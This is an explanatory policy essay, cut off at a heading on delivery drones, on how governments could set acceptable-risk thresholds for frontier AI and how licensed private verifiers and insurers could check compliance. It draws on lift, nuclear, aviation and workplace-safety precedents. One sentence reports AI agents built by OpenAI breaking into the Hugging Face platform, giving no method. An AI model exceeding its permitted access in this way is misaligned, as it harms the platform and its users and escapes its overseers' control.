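# Government thresholds for acceptable AI risk, carried out by private verifiers and insurers

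## Who decides and who checks: the proposed division of labour

Several scholars and lawmakers want to divide the governance of advanced AI between governments and private bodies. A government would decide how much risk from AI models the public should bear. Private bodies, chiefly licensed verifiers, auditors and insurers, would work out how the companies that train those models (developers) can stay within that level of risk, and check that they do. When Connecticut adopted a version of the idea, Gillian Hadfield, who holds a chair in AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, said that "government sets the safety outcomes, licensed experts verify whether those outcomes are met". Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for the scheme, published the remark.

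In spring 2026, Connecticut passed a law that lets a state agency approve up to five verifiers in a pilot. In July, members of the House of Representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require the largest developers to retain federally licensed verifiers. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes both. Pressure grew that month when AI agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported a push for new rules on containment. By mid-September, OpenAI supported the bill's audit requirement, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

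### Setting the level, writing the requirements, checking

An everyday machine shows the division more clearly than AI does. The lift law that follows is imaginary, and so are its numbers.

Suppose a city has 20,000 lifts, and its council passes a law under which no lift may have more than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of a fall that kills or maims someone. Across the city, that allows 0.2 falls a year, or one every five years on average. A limit of 1 in a million would allow 0.02 falls a year, or one every fifty years. If the better brakes needed to meet the stricter limit cost $100 per lift per year, the city would pay $2 million a year to prevent 0.18 falls a year, or about $11 million for each fall prevented. An engineer can work out that figure, but whether to pay it depends on how much the people of the city value a life against everything else $11 million would buy. Setting the acceptable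 level of risk is therefore a value judgement, even though the result is a number.

Someone must then turn the risk limit into requirements. A lift falls only if the hoist fails and the emergency brake also fails. If the hoist has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a year, and the brake fails 1 time in 100, the annual risk of a fall is 1/1,000 × 1/100, or 1 in 100,000, which just meets the legal limit. The law need not mention brakes because it is an outcome standard, a rule that states the required result and leaves the method open. An owner could also meet it with a worse brake and a sturdier hoist. The multiplication assumes that the two parts fail independently, which is optimistic, since a landlord who neglects the hoist probably neglects the brake as well. Spotting that error takes engineering expertise rather than a vote.

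The remaining task is checking. A private inspector licensed by the city tests the brake, reads the maintenance log and passes or fails the lift. This work is also mostly technical, but not entirely. To be 95% confident that a brake misses no more than 1 time in 100, the inspector needs about 300 consecutive tests without a miss. For 80% confidence, the inspector needs about 160. More tests protect riders from bad lifts that pass by luck, but they cost owners money. A council that lets inspectors choose the confidence level therefore gives them a small part of the value judgement, perhaps without noticing.

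With AI the value judgement is harder, partly because the people at risk may have had no choice about it. People choose to step into a lift, but someone killed in an attack with a biological weapon may never have used the model that the attacker relied on. Economists call this kind of harm an externality, because it falls on people who are not party to the decision that causes it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a company that releases a model and thereby accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon. Strangers bear most of that risk, although the company collects the revenue. To say whether 0.01% is too much, somebody has to decide how much to value a human life and future generations, and how cautious to be when the estimates are poor.

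Developers already decide implicitly how much risk is acceptable each time they release a model. Koessler and colleagues point out that a company has strong incentives to find its own risk acceptable in hindsight, and they regard regulators as the most legitimate choice to set the limit. Hadfield and Clark (2023) use democratic theory to reach the same conclusion in *Regulatory Markets*. They argue that institutions answerable to citizens should decide trade-offs between innovation and public welfare, while private regulators who compete for business can supply the methods.

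Those methods are a matter of expertise. Experts have to determine which tests reveal whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, whether the filter on its answers holds up against a determined user, and whether a thief could copy the model from the developer's servers. They cannot yet answer all of these questions. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes the effective assessment of AI systems as an open problem, both technically and as policy. But more knowledge would bring people closer to agreement on these questions, which it would not do for the question of how much a life is worth.

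### Three meanings of "threshold"

Laws and company policies on AI are full of thresholds, and only one kind states how much risk is acceptable.

An **acceptable-risk threshold** is the highest level of risk that a decision-maker permits, such as the council's 1 in 100,000 per year. Koessler and colleagues cite another from U.S. aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The two figures are close, because a year has 8,760 hours and 1 in 100,000 per year is therefore roughly one in a billion per hour. Both thresholds pair a probability with a harm, but a threshold can also be a test without a number. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), for example, a model's anticipated benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk of mass casualties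 or a billion dollars of damage from one incident.

A **capability threshold** is a level of ability in a model, such as substantial help with making a biological weapon, at which the developer must add safeguards. A similar rule for lifts would require a second brake on any lift serving more than ten floors. Floors are easy to count, but their number doesn't measure the risk directly, since a tall lift in good repair may well be safer than a short one in bad repair. Similarly, evaluators can test what a model can do far more easily than they can estimate the chance that it leads to a disaster. That chance also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how skilled they are and how well society has prepared.

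Koessler and colleagues recommend deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds. Developers or regulators would first set the acceptable level of risk, then trace how a model's capabilities could lead to harm, and then find the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit unless the developer added safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold. They recommend this indirect approach because estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to decide a release on their own. But if nobody has set an acceptable level of risk first, there is no way to tell whether a capability threshold corresponds to a risk of one in a thousand or one in a billion.

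A **computing-power threshold** is based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ operations, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives 10²⁶ for the FRONTIER Act. The threshold determines only whom the law covers. It is useful because a developer knows the figure early, often before training starts, whereas a model's abilities become clear only in testing. But it is a crude measure of danger, and Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter to identify models that need closer examination.

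Official documents do not always use these terms as defined here. In 2023 OpenAI called its thresholds "risk thresholds" although it had defined them by what a model could do. The House of Representatives' bill would require large developers to identify the "risk thresholds" they use to judge whether a model has a dangerous capability. Those are also capability thresholds, and the developer chooses them. A document can therefore include "risk thresholds" even if nobody has decided how much risk is acceptable.

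### Who pays when a lift falls

Inspection can make owners careful, and so can liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. Under a negligence rule, the owner of a lift pays only after failing to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the owner pays regardless. American law on products sits between the two. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that since 1998, influential guidance for judges has favoured weighing a design's risks against its usefulness, which is closer to negligence. A court that does this decides what risk was acceptable case by case, after the harm has happened.

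Liability can make the owner pay for an externality. Suppose a fall leads to $5 million in damages. The owner can expect to lose an average of $50 a year with the old brake, at 1 in 100,000, and $5 with the better one, at 1 in a million. Insurers call this quantity, the probability of a loss multiplied by its size, the pure premium, and they add their costs and profit to it when they set the price. The better brake saves the owner $45 a year but costs $100, so the owner keeps the old one. If damages rose to about $11 million, the saving would just cover the cost. The council faced the same $11 million figure when it chose between the two limits, so under liability the value judgement remains but passes to whoever sets the size of the damages.

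This assumes the owner can pay the damages. Suppose the lift belongs to a company with $1 million in assets. The company can lose no more than that, so its expected loss falls to $10 a year and the better brake is worth only $9 to it. The company is judgment-proof, meaning that it could not pay all the damages it would owe, so the threat of them does not fully deter it. AI developers could be in the same position, because a catastrophe could cost more than even a very rich developer owns.

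Compulsory insurance is the usual remedy. The insurer covers the full $5 million, and the owner pays for the risk through a yearly premium, whether or not a lift falls. Insurance also creates moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. Insurers limit it by inspecting the lift, leaving part of each loss with the owner, or charging more for a poor record, so an insurer can end up doing the inspector's work. But it can only do that work if it can see the lift. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that insurers currently cannot tell which AI models their customers run, or whether the safeguards the customers claim to have exist.

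Some losses are too large for any private insurer. Governments have historically acted as insurer of last resort for such losses, for example those from terrorism (Trout, 2024), and taxpayers then bear the risk.

### Four ways to assign the work

The main positions in the debate differ in how they hand out these tasks.

| Position | Who sets the acceptable level | Who checks | Who pays for failure |
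|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed verifiers | Government | Private verifiers with a government licence, whom developers usually choose and pay | The developer; some versions reduce what a certified developer owes |
| Compulsory insurance | Lawmakers, indirectly, through liability rules and the amount of cover they require | Insurers, when they price or refuse cover | The insurer up to the policy limit, then the developer, perhaps government beyond that |
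| Public regulator | A government agency, under powers from the legislature | The same agency | The developer |
| No government threshold | The developer, with courts judging after any harm | The developer, and any auditor it decides to hire | The developer, as far as its assets go; victims bear the rest |

Compulsory insurance is the proposal that least fits the idea of governments setting the acceptable level of risk, because lawmakers don't have to specify a probability. They decide who owes what after a disaster and how much cover a developer must hold. The developer can then go ahead with a model if an insurer will cover it at a price the developer will pay. The Institute for Law & AI prefers this arrangement to licensed verifiers because insurers would risk their own capital on their assessments, while verifiers are paid by the companies they assess.

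Supporters of verifiers often appeal to other industries. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argued for the FRONTIER Act by noting that Boeing does not decide alone whether its planes are ready to fly, drug companies do not have the final say on their own trials, and public companies do not audit their own accounts. Only the accounting example closely matches private verification. In the United States, federal agencies have the last word on aircraft and drugs, so those two examples fit a public regulator at least as well. A July 2026 bill would move AI partway towards that model by authorising the government to shut down or restrict risky models, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*.

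Some people who want no government threshold trust developers to regulate themselves, while others trust the courts. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, is in the second group. In *Liability for AI Harms*, an episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast, he argues that liability law may be the best tool available because it can adapt to a new technology without new legislation.

Actual bills combine elements from more than one row. The FRONTIER Act relies on licensed verifiers for routine assessment, but according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office, it would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model for up to 90 days at a time if it poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

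## How a government can set an acceptable level of risk

Governments have used four main methods to set acceptable-risk thresholds for reactors, aircraft, chemical plants and self-driving cars: fixing a maximum probability, setting bands of risk with a duty to keep improving, comparing a machine with a competent person, and weighing benefits against harms. Legislatures rarely chose the figures. When the U.S. Congress opened the way for commercial nuclear power in 1954, it required "adequate protection" of the public and left an expert agency to define the phrase, which had no numbers attached to it until 1986.

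### Fixed numbers for reactors and aircraft

The delay was partly technical. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* recounts that the agency and its predecessor had no method for estimating a reactor's overall risk until a 1975 study. Engineers designed plants to cope with an assumed set of severe accidents, so nobody had to say how much risk remained. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission told the NRC to explain more clearly how safe it wanted reactors to be.

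The commissioners began with a principle: living near a reactor should add no significant risk to anyone's life or health. They turned it into a number by comparing reactors with everyday accidents. For an average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents. Those accidents killed about 5 in every 10,000 Americans a year, so the limit works out as follows:

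5/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 5/10,000,000 per year

Guidance for advanced reactors that the agency endorsed in 2020 uses this figure of 5 in 10 million. A parallel limit on cancer deaths among people within ten miles is 2 in a million.

The commissioners chose the 0.1% by judgment, not calculation. They considered it low enough that people near a plant would have no special reason to worry, and added that a somewhat higher risk would not necessarily be significant. Because the limit is a percentage of the risk from ordinary accidents, a reactor could become twice as dangerous and still comply if those accidents became twice as common.

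The limit was also hard to apply to a single plant, because an estimate of deaths depends on how fuel melts, how radioactive material escapes and where it goes. Regulators therefore turned to events inside the plant, and look for a chance of severe core damage below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year and a chance of a large release before people can evacuate below 1 in 100,000. The release figure fits the limit on deaths if such a release has a 1 in 20 chance of killing a given person living nearby, since 1/100,000 × 1/20 is 5 in 10 million. Regulators can use the release figure in place of the limit on deaths, much as a capability threshold is meant to stand in for a limit on AI risk.

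Another stand-in failed because nobody had connected it to the limit on deaths. The 1986 policy suggested that a "large release" of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but it didn't define "large". The staff worked on a definition until 1993 and then gave up. They found that, at that frequency, any definition would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the limits on deaths. A legislature that forbids "catastrophic" AI risk without saying how likely or how large leaves its agencies with a similar problem.

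The NRC's nuclear safety goals have two limits as a model for AI. First, the commissioners left out sabotage when they drafted the goals in 1983 because they saw no basis for measuring its probability, and they promised to keep it very low by other means. The goals therefore offer little help with deliberate misuse, one of the main worries about AI. Second, the goals do not decide whether a plant gets a licence. The NRC uses them chiefly to judge its own detailed regulations and to assess whether a new requirement would improve safety enough. A private verifier with an outcome standard and no detailed regulations would have to rely on a numerical threshold much more than the NRC does.

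Aviation regulators set a limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for each potentially catastrophic system failure by dividing up a larger allowance, as the European Union Aviation Safety Agency explains in its guidance on certifying large aeroplanes. Serious accidents with operational or airframe causes were happening about once per million flight-hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one serious accident per 10 million flight-hours from all system failures together. They then assumed, arbitrarily by their own account, that an aeroplane has about 100 potentially catastrophic failures, and gave each a hundredth of the total. This method relied on the record of past crashes, and frontier AI has no comparable record of catastrophes.

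A limit means little until one knows which accidents it covers. Koessler and colleagues illustrate this with American rocket launches, for which the regulator once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. It later replaced them with a single limit of 1 in 10,000, or 100 in a million. This is only slightly higher than the old limits' combined total of 90 in a million, though it is more than three times as high as any one of them.

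### Bands, and a duty to keep improving

British regulators use two thresholds, one above which a risk is intolerable and one below which it is "broadly acceptable". In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, set the upper threshold at a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000 for members of the public and 1 in 1,000 for workers, who get some benefit from the job. It set the lower threshold at 1 in a million. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that the country's nuclear regulator uses the same two figures for the public.

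Between the two lines, a company may run a risk only if it has made that risk as low as reasonably practicable. The duty goes back to the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. A company can refuse a safety measure only if the cost would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit, which is a stricter test than ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

Suppose a chemical plant exposes each of 10,000 neighbours to a 1 in 100,000 chance of death per year, or 0.1 expected deaths a year. A better valve would halve the risk, preventing 0.05 deaths a year. If the government values preventing a death at £2 million, the valve is worth £100,000 a year. If it cost £150,000 a year, it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the owner would probably still have to fit it, because a cost of 1.5 times the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate. If it cost £2 million a year, 20 times the benefit, the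 owner could refuse. If each neighbour's risk were 1 in 5,000 per year, the owner would have to reduce it below the upper line, whatever the cost, or shut the plant down.

The duty keeps pressure on a company to improve after it has met the upper limit. Critics quoted by Koessler and colleagues call it vague and blame it for excessive caution and lost innovation. It would also complicate the proposed division of labour for AI. If a government set the two limits and left the range between them to private verifiers, the verifiers would have to decide what counts as gross disproportion. That decision is partly a judgement about how much to spend on saving lives.

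Both British lines concern the risk to one person, which is a poor guide to the risk of catastrophe. If a country of 300 million people faces a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an event that kills 1,000 of them, the average resident's yearly risk of death rises by about 1 in 3 billion. That is thousands of times below the "broadly acceptable" line. Many regulators therefore also set a limit, called a societal risk threshold, for single events that kill many people.

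Regulators nearly agree on a threshold for individual risk, with many using 1 in a million per year, but they have no such consensus on societal risk. A survey of industries and countries, cited by Koessler and colleagues, found that the acceptable yearly probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. British limits on transporting dangerous substances were at the lenient end, and Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels were at the strict end. A government that copied its threshold for AI disasters from another industry could therefore justify figures that differ by a factor of 100,000.

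### Comparing the machine with a careful driver

Britain already has a legal safety threshold for one kind of AI, self-driving vehicles, and it is stated as a comparison rather than a probability. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles that aim to make the vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make the roads safer than they would be without these vehicles.

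The strictness of the test depends on which human drivers the car is compared with. Road crashes in Britain kill about five people per billion vehicle miles, including deaths caused by drunk, tired and reckless drivers. Suppose the rate would be two if every driver were careful and competent. A self-driving car with a rate of three would save lives by replacing average drivers, but it would fail a test based on careful and competent ones. Parliament was willing to give up some of those early gains for a standard that people already apply to one another. British criminal law defines dangerous driving as driving that falls far below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver.

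The full scheme is not yet running. In June 2025 the government said it would implement the Act in the second half of 2027, and small pilots of taxi and bus services without a safety driver could begin in spring 2026. Ministers also had to turn the phrase into safety principles that engineers can test against, and in summer 2025 they were still collecting evidence on how to do it.

The comparison works for cars because humans already drive on the same roads and leave a long record of crashes. A general-purpose model has no such counterpart. The nearest equivalent is marginal risk, the extra risk a model adds to some baseline. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, developers choose different baselines, and some use human performance, for example.

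Baselines can also drift upward if each release is compared with what is already on the market. If ten successive releases each add a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000, every developer can call its own contribution small while the total reaches 1 in 10,000. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies could behave recklessly because they expect their competitors to. For existing dangers such as cyberattacks, they would still measure the increase AI causes, but in absolute rather than percentage terms, because, they point out, a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

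### Weighing benefits against risks

A risk limit that ignores benefits can forbid technology that is worth having despite its risks. The FRONTIER Act's benefit test is meant to prevent this, and regulators elsewhere have tried something similar using numbers.

An acceptable level of risk is simplest to set when a government is choosing between two ways of getting the same benefit, because it doesn't have to value the benefit itself. In 1980 the expert committee that advises the U.S. nuclear regulator compared reactors with coal plants. It estimated that pollution from a coal plant would kill between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity. For the same output from a nuclear plant, it proposed to treat more than 10 delayed cancer deaths as unacceptable and to aim for fewer than two.

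Where the benefits differ, someone has to convert them to a common scale. Shipping regulators took aviation as their model because it has good statistics and an excellent safety record. They used airline revenue to measure the benefit of air travel per death, then applied that ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues think AI may need a systematic analysis of this kind because its benefits may be unlike those of any other industry. But they doubt that revenue would capture those benefits, since a basic scientific discovery may earn its developer almost nothing.

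*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) applies this method to the question of what probability of human extinction a benevolent planner would tolerate in exchange for faster growth. In a simplified version of the question, the answer depends heavily on how the planner values each outcome. If a future without advanced AI is worth 100, a future with it is worth 110, and extinction is worth zero, the planner breaks even when (1 − p) × 110 = 100, so the highest tolerable probability of extinction, p, is about 9%. If people are already comfortable and extra wealth adds little to their welfare, the future with advanced AI might be worth only 101, and the tolerable probability falls to about 1%.

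Even a 1% risk is enormous by a safety regulator's standards. A test that only compares benefits with risks can approve a risk that large if the analyst is optimistic enough about the benefits. It can also approve a risk that everybody bears even if the benefits go mainly to a company and its customers. For a catastrophe, it therefore seems safer to weigh benefits against risks only below a fixed upper limit, as in the British bands, than to have no such limit.

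### Watching what people do, or asking them

In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr proposed using the public's behaviour to estimate how much risk it accepts. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* he compared deaths per hour of exposure with monetary benefits for activities such as driving, flying, hunting and using electricity. He assumed that society had reached a roughly acceptable balance between risk and benefit by trial and error. From the data he inferred that people accept risks about 1,000 times greater when they choose them than when others impose them. He also inferred that the acceptable risk rises with about the cube of the benefit, so an activity with twice the benefit may be about eight times as dangerous.

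Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues doubted that the risks people take show what they find acceptable. People may drive because they have no bus, or smoke because they misjudge the danger. For *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), they asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, to rate the benefits and risks of 30 activities and technologies, and to say how much safer each needed to be or how much riskier it could acceptably be. The participants thought most current risks were too high. Their ratings of existing risks showed little relation to their ratings of benefits, though one would expect a relation if society had already struck a sensible balance. The levels of risk they considered acceptable, however, were higher for more beneficial activities.

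The two sides agreed that benefits can justify risk, but disagreed about whether the present level of risk is evidence of consent. The 1978 survey had a small, unrepresentative sample, and respondents can demand more safety without giving anything up. But Starr's method has a serious problem when applied to AI catastrophes. Someone who pays for a chatbot to write letters shows that they find the letters worth the subscription, but not that they accept the risk of a stranger using the same model to build a weapon, because cancelling the subscription would not remove that risk.

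Surveys can produce numbers for acceptable risk when the hazard is familiar. Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu surveyed 499 people about traffic risks from human-driven and self-driving vehicles for *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019). They concluded that self-driving vehicles would have to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones to be tolerable. Half the respondents wanted a risk about a hundred times lower than the current traffic risk. The British test of a careful and competent driver may therefore demand less safety than the public would.

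Polls on advanced AI show that people are cautious, but not what level of risk they would accept. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on the technology, polled 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. About 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. A legislature would still have to choose a level, because "proven safe" could mean a risk of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a billion.

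### What a threshold for frontier AI would do

Koessler and colleagues give several reasons for regulators to make that choice. A threshold stated in deaths or dollars of damage applies to both cyberattacks and biological weapons, so safety spending can go where it prevents the most harm. Capability thresholds set separately for each danger may permit ten times more risk in one field than in another without anyone noticing. An acceptable-risk threshold also commits a developer to act on its own risk estimates. Like other outcome standards, it need not go out of date as quickly as a list of required safeguards.

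For now, they advise using such thresholds to inform decisions, not to settle them. For example, a developer whose estimate exceeded the limit might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run further tests, instead of automatically cancelling the release. A developer that knows the limit also has a reason to produce an estimate just below it. To make that harder, they suggest asking different experts about different steps, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, so that no single assessor controls the final figure. They still expect that regulators may have to make their own estimates.

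*Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* puts more weight on the numbers. It too would have developers derive capability thresholds from a risk limit, but it would pair each threshold with a target for how well the safeguards must work once a model crosses it. It argues for this partly on grounds of accountability, since outsiders cannot dispute a developer's reasoning for its capability thresholds if the developer gives none. With an uncertain number, outsiders can at least see the assumptions behind it, though the public could trust it too much if they mistake it for a measurement.

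In *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, Veve Fry (2025) argues that some AI harms are so uncertain that nobody can calculate their probability or impact, and that deciding what counts as a risk already favours dominant groups' interests over those of marginalised people. The argument about whose interests are favoured supports giving the decision to an accountable government. The argument about uncertainty is harder to answer, and it is one reason to let a threshold guide decisions without dictating them.

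Developers have mostly avoided numerical thresholds. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 of them promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. The frameworks they then published rely largely on phrases such as "meaningful uplift" to someone making a biological weapon, which *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) considers too imprecise to enforce consistently. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of 4% for setting a risk tolerance, partly because the developer had promised to avoid "severe harm" without defining it. Researchers have not agreed on figures either. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) say in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* that it is unclear which specific thresholds would be appropriate.

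Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has made one of the few explicit proposals. In a press article, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he argues that if a 1 in 10 million yearly chance of a nuclear meltdown is acceptable, the acceptable chance of human extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. He concludes that current AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous.

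His starting point is stricter than the U.S. regulator's guideline for severe core damage, which is 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. But extinction is so much worse than a meltdown that his conclusion could hold with a less strict starting point. Even a 1 in a million yearly chance of extinction, which would be broadly acceptable under the British threshold for individual risk, amounts to about 8,000 expected deaths a year in a world of 8 billion people, not counting anyone who would have been born later.

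The better-known percentages for AI catastrophe are forecasts, not proposed limits. The same article reports forecasts of 25% from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and 10% from Sundar Pichai of Google. *The Economics of p(doom)* reports that in March 2026 the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points. Spread evenly over the remaining years, 3% is roughly 1 in 2,500 per year, which is 40,000 times the laxer of Russell's two limits and would still be above it if the forecast were a thousand times too high.

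### Sharing out a national risk budget

Suppose a state decides to accept a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an AI incident that kills more than 1,000 people. Taken literally, this is lax: the British rules on transporting dangerous substances treat the same probability of 1,000 deaths as unacceptable. Six developers operate in the country, and the government divides the allowance equally, much as aviation regulators divided theirs among failures. Each developer may then create a yearly risk of

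1/10,000 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.7 in 100,000

The sum treats each incident as involving only one developer. If an attacker used two companies' models, it would be unclear whose share the incident should count against. The sum also treats all incidents above 1,000 deaths alike, so a developer could use its whole allowance on a risk of killing millions. The government could add stricter limits for larger disasters, such as 1 in a million for 100,000 deaths, and divide those among developers as well.

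When a seventh developer arrives, equal shares fall to about 1.4 in 100,000. The original six must each cut their risk by a seventh, although none of them has become more dangerous. If the government instead gives the newcomer 1.7 in 100,000 and keeps the others' limits unchanged, the total rises to nearly 1.2 in 10,000 and exceeds the overall limit. Holding back part of the budget for newcomers would avoid both outcomes, but the existing developers would have to meet tighter limits from the start.

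Equal shares also ignore benefits. A developer whose model speeds up the search for new drugs gets the same allowance as one that offers a slightly cheaper copy of an existing chatbot. The government could award shares according to expected benefit, but it would again have to compare benefits, which is difficult. Or it could let developers buy and sell shares, as power companies trade pollution permits. Trading would move the allowance to whoever would pay most for it, but as in the shipping case, revenue is an unreliable guide to social value. Buyers and sellers would also need estimates of each developer's risk that they could trust. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *AIGI gold standard risk tiers convening* (2025) called for standard risk tiers partly because it is currently hard to see how much each system and developer contributes to the overall risk.

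Foreign models are the biggest obstacle to a limit on total risk, because people can reach them over the internet or download them, and an attacker abroad can use one against the country's hospitals or power grid. Under a limit of 1 in 10,000, if foreign models create a risk of 4 in 100,000, only 6 in 100,000 remains for the six domestic developers, or 1 in 100,000 each. If foreign models alone exceed the limit, the state could close its whole industry and still miss its target. It would then probably limit only the risk that its own developers add. The state could meet that limit, but it would no longer cover all the risk residents face.

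Koessler and colleagues suggest that an AI threshold may have to count harm anywhere in the world, because developers offer their services globally. If ten states each gave their developers an annual risk budget of 1 in 10,000, the world would face a risk of about 1 in 1,000 per year, a level that none of them had chosen.

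## The case for licensed private verifiers

Once a government has chosen an acceptable level of risk, someone has to turn it into tests and safeguards that developers can apply. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) proposes giving this work to competing private companies. Governments would license these companies, and every developer would have to hire one.

Jack Clark worked at OpenAI at the time, and Hadfield was also affiliated with it. Clark later co-founded Anthropic and was its head of policy in 2025, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Can a market-based regulatory framework help govern AI?*. Anthropic is one of the developers that would have to buy oversight under the proposal. These ties don't make the argument wrong, but a company may well prefer a regulator it can choose and dismiss, so the parts of the design meant to keep private regulators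 strict deserve close scrutiny.

### What governments and companies lack

In the final 2026 version of their argument, Hadfield and Clark argue that neither governments nor companies can regulate AI well alone. Governments have a "technical deficit" because their laws do not specify what an AI system must do in terms an engineer could test. Companies can supply that detail, but leaving it to them creates a "democratic deficit" because voters cannot remove the people who then make choices about values.

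A Canadian toy rule sets a precise test for flammability. A doll fails if its fabric, held at 45 degrees, catches fire within one second of touching a flame and the fire then spreads 127 millimetres in seven seconds or less. Any manufacturer can run that test, but nobody has an equivalent for an AI system that must be "fair" or "robust". The main international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, has each company set its own objectives and adopt procedures for pursuing them, so the company decides what counts as good enough.

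Clark and Hadfield trace the technical deficit to money and talent. In 2017 Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $16.5 billion on research and development, while the U.S. National Science Foundation spent about $6 billion. The people who design regulations mostly trained in the humanities and social sciences. Companies with better engineers than their regulator can also outwit it, as carmakers did when they built software that detected emissions tests and changed how the engine ran.

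China is a partial counterexample, which Hadfield and Clark discuss. After a 2023 regulation on generative AI, a Chinese standards committee quickly produced tests that require a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. So a state can write precise requirements quickly, but they may not be the right ones. If each rewording of a dangerous question had an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, an attacker who tried 20 rewordings would succeed about 64% of the time.

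The lack of democratic control over private standards matters only where people disagree about the goal. In 1836 the Franklin Institute, a private body, developed safety standards for steam boilers, which had been exploding on riverboats. No vote was needed because everyone agreed that boilers should not explode. AI standards cover more contested questions, such as when a hiring system discriminates, and engineers employed by the companies that will use the standards write most of them. The public also has to pay to read them. Hadfield and Clark spent about $2,500 on 14 standards.

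In the 2023 version, Hadfield and Clark cited a European law as an example of lawmakers making such a choice. The law requires very large online platforms to offer users at least one alternative to content that an algorithm has ranked for them. Hadfield and Clark did not take a view on whether this was the right requirement and said only that elected bodies had chosen it.

### The three-party design

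In a regulatory market, the government first sets an outcome, which can be a metric or a principle. For self-driving cars, a metric might be a maximum accident rate, and a principle might be that the public should stay confident in road safety. An acceptable-risk threshold stated as a probability would be a metric. *How AI regulation can drive Canada's economic future* (Hadfield, 2025) refers to systems meeting "the risk levels set by government".

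Next, the government licenses private regulators, which may be businesses or nonprofits. To get a licence, an applicant must show that its methods achieve the outcome. A licensed regulator can then write detailed requirements, monitor developers and, if the government authorises it, fine them. It has much more power than an inspector. A private regulator of self-driving cars, for example, might analyse vehicle data to spot dangerous behaviour, and even change the manufacturer's algorithms.

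The law would require each developer to buy these services, but the developer could choose its private regulator and switch later. The government would audit the results and could suspend, revoke or attach conditions to a private regulator's licence. Clark and Hadfield expect this to be easier than direct regulation, because an agency might have to watch five or ten private regulators instead of a thousand companies. The agency would still need its own technical experts to tell whether the private regulators' methods worked.

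The design is also meant to work without governments agreeing on a single global set of rules. Hadfield and Clark imagine seven private regulators that check whether facial recognition treats different groups equally. Some examine the training data, some run statistical tests on the results, and one presents test cases to jury-like panels. Each country licenses the regulators whose methods it trusts, and a company picks one that is acceptable everywhere it wants to sell.

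Medical device regulation offers a precedent. Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States accept a single audit by an approved private auditor as evidence that a manufacturer meets their quality rules. According to Clark and Hadfield, the number of participating manufacturers rose from 222 in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018. The programme shows that private auditors can serve several countries at once. But the governments still write the rules, some of them highly prescriptive, so it doesn't show whether auditors can work when governments set only the required outcome. Clark and Hadfield thought it too early to judge how well the programme worked.

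### An example with delivery drones

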